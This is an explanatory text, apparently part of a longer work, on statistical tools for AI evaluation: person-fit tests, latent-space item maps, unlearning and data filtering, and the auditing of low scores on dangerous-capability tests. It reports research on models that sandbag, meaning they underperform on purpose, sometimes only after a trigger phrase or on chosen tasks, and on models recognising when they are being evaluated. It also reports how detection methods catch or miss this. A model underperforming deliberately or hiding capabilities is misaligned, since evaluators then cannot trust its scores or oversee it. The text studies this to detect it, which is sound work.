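A DIF study needs many tuned models, but a person-fit statistic can examine one. It measures how surprising a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Suppose a model's estimated ability gives it a 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% chance of passing four questions. The probability that it passes only the two easy ones is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 52%. Passing only the two hard ones would give it the same score, but the probability of that pattern is 0.04%.

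The most common version takes the logarithm of this probability, called l, and compares it with what an ordinary test-taker of the same ability would produce:

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l).

For the two patterns in the example, l_z is 0.8 and −5.1. When l_z is strongly negative, the score may not mean what it usually does. Examiners use such values to look for cheating and careless answers.

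*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, tested this on its 192 chat models using eight safety benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. An answer counted as correct if the benchmark rewarded it, which usually meant a refusal, so θ measures a tendency more than a skill.

This is a small sample by the standards of human testing. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that benchmark data often have few test-takers and many questions, conditions the usual estimation methods were not designed for. Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated each question's discrimination separately in each half. The 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark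 and 38% on another. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised those figures to 68% and 76%.

The analysis favored three separate tendencies: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about requests that are harmful in context. Together they accounted for 77% of the variation in the models' benchmark-level abilities. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones, so an average of all eight benchmarks could hide a large change in both. Three sets of 25 well-chosen questions estimated the three tendencies more accurately than random sets of the same size.

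To test person-fit, the researchers used 196 direct requests from HarmBench. A system prompt, written as a plain instruction, a persona or an incentive, told a model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The model had to follow the prompt on every question, only in the model's weakest category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase. The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was below −0.87, a cutoff that also flags 10% of models behaving normally.

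| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every question | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The person-fit test flagged nearly all the models that changed their behavior on some questions, but missed most of those that changed it on every question. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere gives much the same answers as a different model that is naturally more cautious, so its pattern of answers doesn't look unusual. Using 100 questions instead of 196 made little difference. With 100 questions and the plain prompt, the test flagged all 11 runs that targeted one category and 1 of the 11 uniform runs.

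The researchers call this sandbagging, but the extra caution raised the models' scores because HarmBench rewards refusals. The experiment therefore shows that person-fit can detect selective changes in behavior, but only suggests that it would detect a model hiding a skill. The models were also following a prompt, and the researchers expect fine-tuned models could be harder to detect.

If one model in 20 behaved selectively and the test caught 93% of them, about two-thirds of all flags would be false. Matching models on narrower scores removed most of the DIF flags in the HarmBench audit by Stewart and colleagues, so matching on a single overall score can make an ordinary mix of tendencies look suspicious. Rivera and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only direct requests.

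A person-fit test would distinguish the two clearest outcomes of the crossed design. It would flag the format problem, because the tuned model fails easy JSON questions while passing harder ones in the other formats, but not the common drop, where the model looks like an ordinary weaker model. If the test mixed subjects, a flag wouldn't prove a format problem, because a real loss in one subject would also make the model fail questions that are easy for its overall ability.

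### A model's own earlier record

Rivera and colleagues caught most of the uniform cases by comparing each model's θ with its own earlier value. They re-estimated θ from 40 questions and flagged any shift larger than the smallest gap that 40 questions can reliably detect at that level. Extra caution on every question raised θ by a median of 1.69 logits, and this check flagged 84% of those runs. Extra caution on only some questions raised θ by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, so this check works best alongside the item test. Flagging a run when either test flagged it caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind, but it also produces more false alarms than using one test.

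A θ of 0 is unremarkable on its own, but if the same model used to have a θ of 1, something has changed. The drop doesn't show what changed, though. The researchers estimated the new θ with every question's difficulty fixed at its old value, so any change in the model's answers could appear only as a change in θ, even if the real cause was that every question had become harder for that model. In their experiment they knew the cause because they had written the system prompt.

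Comparing individual answers has the same limit. The researchers also saved models' answers and checked whether the same online service later gave the same ones. This method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and could tell apart models with nearly equal abilities. One service's answers differed from those it had given two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions in a truthfulness benchmark, when ordinary variation would have produced about 2%. The company might have replaced the model, stored its weights less precisely or changed the software that runs it.

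A developer who fine-tunes a model already has the untuned model's answers as an earlier record. In the ability check, the fall from 70% to 50% would appear as a fall in θ. This would help confirm that the change is larger than expected by chance, but the developer would still need other evidence to explain it.

### Maps of models and questions

A single θ can also hide the way a model fails. The latent space item response model, or LSIRM, adds a map on which every language model and every question has a position. In November 2026, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied it to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They used the formula

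logit P = θ + β − distance,

where β is how easy the question is, and the distance is between the language model and the question on the map. The closer the two are, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. The positions come only from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so the evaluator has to work out what questions in the same area have in common.

Questions near each other on the map often shared a correct answer. In one logic task, the "yes" questions lay in one area and the "no" questions in another, because some models passed only one kind. One model passed all 122 "yes" questions and none of the 128 "no" questions, and another did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% could be mistaken for weak reasoning, but each model probably gave the same answer every time. A third model passed 92% of the questions, with similar results on both kinds. If fine-tuning turned a model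 like the third into one like the first, the model would move toward the "yes" questions on the map, and the evaluator would know to look for a new answering habit.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer is correct. Two models had almost equal totals, 3,253 and 3,239 right answers, but differed on 2,158 questions. One was a small Phi model and the other a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. After the researchers removed the answer-related part of each score, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The DeepSeek model had been especially weak on yes-or-no questions relative to its other results. The format could be the cause, but those questions may also require reasoning that the model does badly.

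The map doesn't solve the problem of a uniform drop. If fine-tuning lowers every logit by the same amount, the formula can still express this as a lower θ or as a higher difficulty for every question. It can also express the drop as a greater distance between the model and every question, so θ alone no longer measures overall performance. The DeepSeek model had a θ of 3.9 and the Phi model had a θ of −0.6, but the DeepSeek model was also much farther from the average question, and the two scored nearly the same.

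Luo and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment with 18 models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks. Two conditions used the same prompt and differed only in scoring. One compared the probabilities of the option letters, and the other compared the probabilities of the full answers. Scoring the letters made questions with the same correct answer cluster more strongly on the map. The scoring rule can therefore create some of the pattern that an evaluator might attribute to the models.

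They then checked whether a statistical correction could replace a change of format. Among 17 of the models, the ranking from letter scoring correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from scoring the full answers without showing letters. When the researchers estimated and removed each model's letter-related effects, the correlation fell to 0.88. Full-answer scoring isn't a perfect standard, but the correction clearly did not reproduce the scores from that format. An evaluator who suspects a format effect should rerun the questions in another format instead of trying to subtract the effect from the scores.

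## Low scores in dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers test new models for skills that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The results help them decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other harms, a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

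Developers want low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, so they have little reason to question them. A team that would look for a broken parser if its model suddenly failed at arithmetic may release a model that fails at planning a cyberattack without a similar check. If the capability was only hidden, a user may find it later.

The cost of that mistake raises the amount of evidence a developer needs. Suppose that wrongly calling a hidden capability absent does 99 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a harmless model. If p is the probability that the capability is hidden, treating it as absent is the better choice only when

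99p < 1 − p,

which means that p has to be below 1%. In the earlier example of a recovery test that finds 90% of hidden capabilities, a failure to recover anything lowered p from 50% to 10%. That may be low enough to start repairing a model's arithmetic, but it is ten times too high here.

### Four reasons and four comparisons

A tuned model may score low on dangerous tasks because it refuses them, because its developer deliberately removed the knowledge, because it is sandbagging, or because it never had the capability. A different comparison helps test for each cause.

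| Reason | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A version of the same model trained without refusals | That version scores much higher |
| Removal | The model after retraining on some of the removed facts, tested on others | The other facts stay lost |
| Sandbagging | The model after training on one or a few correct answers | Its score jumps far more than a harmless model's does |
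| Never had it | A model whose training data left out the knowledge | Both do equally badly and learn the material equally slowly |

Refusal is the easiest cause of a low score to check. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. It scored 0 on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while human experts score about 20%. Further training that rewarded compliance brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. After additional training on biology and web browsing, it scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to new skill, so only part of the rise reflects ability the model already had.

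A model can also refuse a task it could not do anyway. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 refused to run harmful influence campaigns, and that a "helpful-only" version, trained without refusals, was still far from able to run one autonomously. In September, Anthropic again used a helpful-only version to test Mythos 5.1 for the same skill.

Some safeguards lie outside the model's own training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which fewer customers can use, has the relevant ones lifted. A low biology score for Fable 5 therefore reveals little about the underlying model's abilities. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), some of Fable 5's new safeguards were silent at first, though Anthropic soon made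 them visible. An outside evaluator who ran into a silent safeguard could record a low score without seeing a refusal.

Testing a helpful-only version of a model does not rule out sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* trained two sandbagging models to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the hidden performance did not return, and most other scores got worse. The paper also warns that training against open refusals could accidentally teach a model to underperform without saying so.

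### Matching models on harmless questions

Psychometric tools can show whether a low score is specific to dangerous questions. An evaluator estimates each model's ability from harmless questions in the same field, then checks whether the model does worse on the dangerous ones than that ability predicts. Suppose ordinary models that answer 70% of the harmless biology questions correctly get 55% of the dangerous ones right, and those that answer 35% of the harmless ones correctly get 20% of the dangerous ones right. The table shows six hypothetical kinds of model. The questions require written answers, so guessing adds almost nothing to the scores.

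| Kind of model | Harmless questions | Dangerous questions | Predicted on dangerous questions | DIF flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous questions | 70% | 5% | 55% | Yes |
| Lost the dangerous knowledge through removal | 70% | 5% | 55% | Yes |
| Sandbags on dangerous questions | 70% | 5% | 55% | Yes |
| Never saw the dangerous material | 70% | 5% | 55% | Yes |
| Is weak at all biology | 35% | 20% | 20% | No |
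| Sandbags on all biology | 35% | 20% | 20% | No |

With enough models of each kind, a flag would rule out general weakness in biology as the explanation for the low score. It would not distinguish refusal, removal and selective sandbagging from one another, or from the case of a model that knows ordinary biology but never saw the dangerous material, because the scores are the same in all four cases. Reading the replies would identify open refusals, but telling the other cases apart requires the comparisons above.

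The last two rows show that the absence of a flag does not rule out hidden ability. If a model hides its ability throughout the field, its results look like those of an ordinary weaker model, and a person-fit test does not distinguish the two either.

The harmless questions must also be ones that the suspected cause doesn't affect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped with the dangerous material. Removing knowledge of one topic can also damage knowledge of related topics. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It filtered medical text out of a model's training data, then applied RMU, a removal method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen topic. Compared with an ordinary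 model, the error rose by 4.69 on medical questions and by 1.13 on biology questions. An evaluator who matched models on those biology questions would underestimate the model's general ability, and so underestimate how specific the damage was.

Multiple-choice tests are also a problem because a model can answer some questions correctly without the knowledge being tested. WMDP-Bio, a widely used test of knowledge related to biological threats, has four options per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that scores each answer separately without listing the options. Even so, training models on deliberately false biology often raised the models' scores, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned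 to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

### Whether removal removes the knowledge

Researchers call deliberate removal "unlearning". A developer trains the model further to make it worse on a chosen topic while keeping its other abilities. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave a strict definition of success. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If removal has worked, the weights should be no different from what they would have been had the other answer been true. In symbols,

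I(W, Y) = 0,

where W is the weights after removal, Y is the true answer, and I is the mutual information, or how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They collected facts that give almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. After applying a removal method to all five, they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They did the same to the original model and computed

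recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three ways of making a model forget facts: training it on wrong answers, penalizing it for predicting text that contains the facts, and RMU, which disrupts its internal activations on that text. The model was then retrained on some of the facts to see whether it recovered the others. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided the method had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights.

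The 88% recovery rate is somewhat too high because the test questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 65% and the treated model 57%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but it would be 80% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores. This does not change the conclusion.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before removing them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model was nearly perfect, a rate below 35% is close to what a model that never learned the birthdays would reach. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than original training does. If they are right, tests that teach a model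 facts in order to remove them can make a removal method look more thorough than it is.

Deeb and Roger also built a harder case, in which a model hid some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. But the method can miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the model, and it works only for independent facts. They give coding as an example of a skill that is hard to test this way, and many dangerous capabilities are also skills.

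Later work has mostly agreed with them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that six removal methods tended either to leave knowledge that changing the prompt's emphasis could bring back or to damage the model broadly. None of the methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning on related documents. A developer who keeps control of the weights can repeat the removal with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, but someone who publishes the weights cannot. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case in which very brief training on unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities RMU had suppressed. Unrelated examples can't teach those capabilities, so this is better evidence that they were hidden than if they had returned after training on the topic itself.

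Newer methods do better on some tests. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared treated models with one that had never trained on the removed material. After brief retraining on a tenth of that material, the model treated with the best method stayed close to the one that had never trained on it. This is encouraging, though an attacker could retrain for much longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another resistant method, but its experiments cover only one way of recovering knowledge, so it warns that developers may trust removal too much.

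### Models that never learned the material

The surest way to keep a model from having some piece of knowledge is to leave that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents and did not reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the other options.

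These models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best removal methods withstood. The difference was clearest when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Models whose knowledge had only been suppressed quickly recovered it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. An evaluator can run the same check on a tuned model.

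A model that doesn't know a fact may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool might still be useful to an attacker. Mild filtering may also have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced.

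How quickly a model relearns something seems a natural measure of how much it had kept. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removal with filtering, again using medicine as the stand-in. Before any retraining, the model treated with RMU was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But it needed the least retraining to catch up with an ordinary model, which suggests it had kept the most. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much retraining, and one trained with individual medical words and phrases blanked out needed 13 times as much.

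The measure works less well in the other direction. Glarou and Jaggi trained four models of about a billion parameters each on filtered data, then measured how much medical text each needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They interrupted one model's original training at regular intervals to make it worse at predicting medical documents, which they call suppression.

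| Model | Extra error on medical questions before retraining | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Words and phrases filtered | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Documents filtered, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Documents filtered, with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 |

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text as the model that had never seen the documents. Missing knowledge alone can't explain this gap, so suppression must have made medicine harder to learn. Slow relearning can therefore mean that something is obstructing the training, so it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In 2024, Deeb and Roger raised this objection to relearning speed, along with the lack of a reliable baseline. If a model relearns faster than a never-taught model learns, that is still good evidence that it kept some knowledge.

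### The sandbagging audit

Sandbagging is a concern partly because models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared, based on its internal activity, to be largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could catch a model that underperforms. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two of the five were sandbagging, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. Both were password-locked so that the red team could prove the ability was there. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives,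 to attract suspicion.

The rules of the game barred the harmless models from scoring more than five points below the models they came from on any task. The researchers say they needed this limit because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost a capability.

The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading replies, trying prompts and examining internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or higher for each of the three harmless models, and it was confident about releasing only Cedar. One of the harmless models was a copy of the small reference model that the team already trusted, with inactive layers added to make it look larger. The team expected more from a model as large as this one seemed, so it found the model's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

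Prompting was an unreliable way to identify sandbagging, because harmless models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, even with prompts unrelated to the task. Probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged Cedar. The double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not rely on them.

In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a task raised its score on that task above its password-unlocked level, and the improvement carried over to other tasks. The team now identified Cedar and cleared one harmless model. But it dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak because it had trained Oak only on other tasks, which did not improve Oak's score on the hacking exercises. The team finished with two of five right. When the researchers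 later trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, its score rose by about 35 points.

That result shows both the method's strength and its main weakness. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain was not due to sandbagging. One harmless model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Training on one game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

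The researchers conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task before relying on a low score. Besides the concern that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, they caution that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might do well during training and underperform again elsewhere. They also note that both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model and that the tasks had clear right answers. For open-ended work such as research, perhaps nobody can write a correct answer to train on.

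### What developers now do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, commits the company to measuring the full extent of a model's capabilities before release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company combines automated tests with less frequent, more thorough ones, and treats sandbagging as a research category, separate from its three main categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI wrote the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, drawing partly on a proposal from METR, an independent evaluator.

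Under the newer framework, OpenAI treats the result of any one elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts and tools may appear later. It also uses some evaluations to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A score can help rule this out only if it is far enough below the threshold to allow for better elicitation. The framework calls for safety margins but does not give a general formula for them.

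OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on early tests and expert opinion, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. The announcement did not claim that Astra had them. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that a capability is absent, which seems appropriate because wrongly assuming absence is likely to do more harm than wrongly assuming presence.

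For models with public weights, evaluators also have to consider what the model could do after other people modify it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should include a reasonable range of feasible changes, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might if they had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch.

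In biology, the resulting model was generally the best of the open models tested. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, the original gpt-oss never refused the tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level hacking contests by less than the margin of error, and three other elicitation methods each added at most four points. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Low scores that persist after this many attempts to raise them, and that have a visible cause with little to do with security,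 are fairly good evidence of a real lack of skill.

Wallace and colleagues note that they may still have underestimated the model because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

### How much elicitation is enough

A developer can always try one more prompt or train for another week. Critics of open-ended effort object that it eventually adds new abilities instead of revealing existing ones. Oak supports their objection, since a single example raised its score by far more than the hidden ability accounted for. Data filtering supports it too, because a model whose training data excluded a subject can still learn that subject from enough of the right text. If success after unlimited training counted as a capability, nearly every model would have almost any capability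 tested.

The objection that fine-tuning may teach a skill instead of uncovering it has less force for a model with public weights, because a victim is no better off either way. The right limit on fine-tuning is what a realistic attacker could afford. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably cost more.

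Even then, if another public model reaches the same score after the same training, releasing this one gives an attacker little that is new. Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning for gpt-oss, but they did not fine-tune the other open models, so their comparison probably understates those models' capabilities and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by contrast. They also point out that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter.

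The objection is stronger for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Most users can only write prompts, so a skill that appears after heavy training may never be available to them. Evaluators still have a reason to train such a model, because a sandbagging model could underperform on every prompt. They can address the objection with the control used in other recovery tests, which is to give the same brief training to a comparison model that lacks the capability.

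None of this determines when evaluators should stop if they recover no capability. One way to decide is to measure how often the procedure misses capabilities known to be present. In the earlier case, the odds were even at the start and the test wrongly reported a recovery 10% of the time. For a negative result to bring the probability of a hidden capability below 1%, that test would have to miss fewer than about 0.9% of hidden capabilities. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 330 successes in a row on models with known hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had four such models, including two from a practice round, all built by its own researchers.
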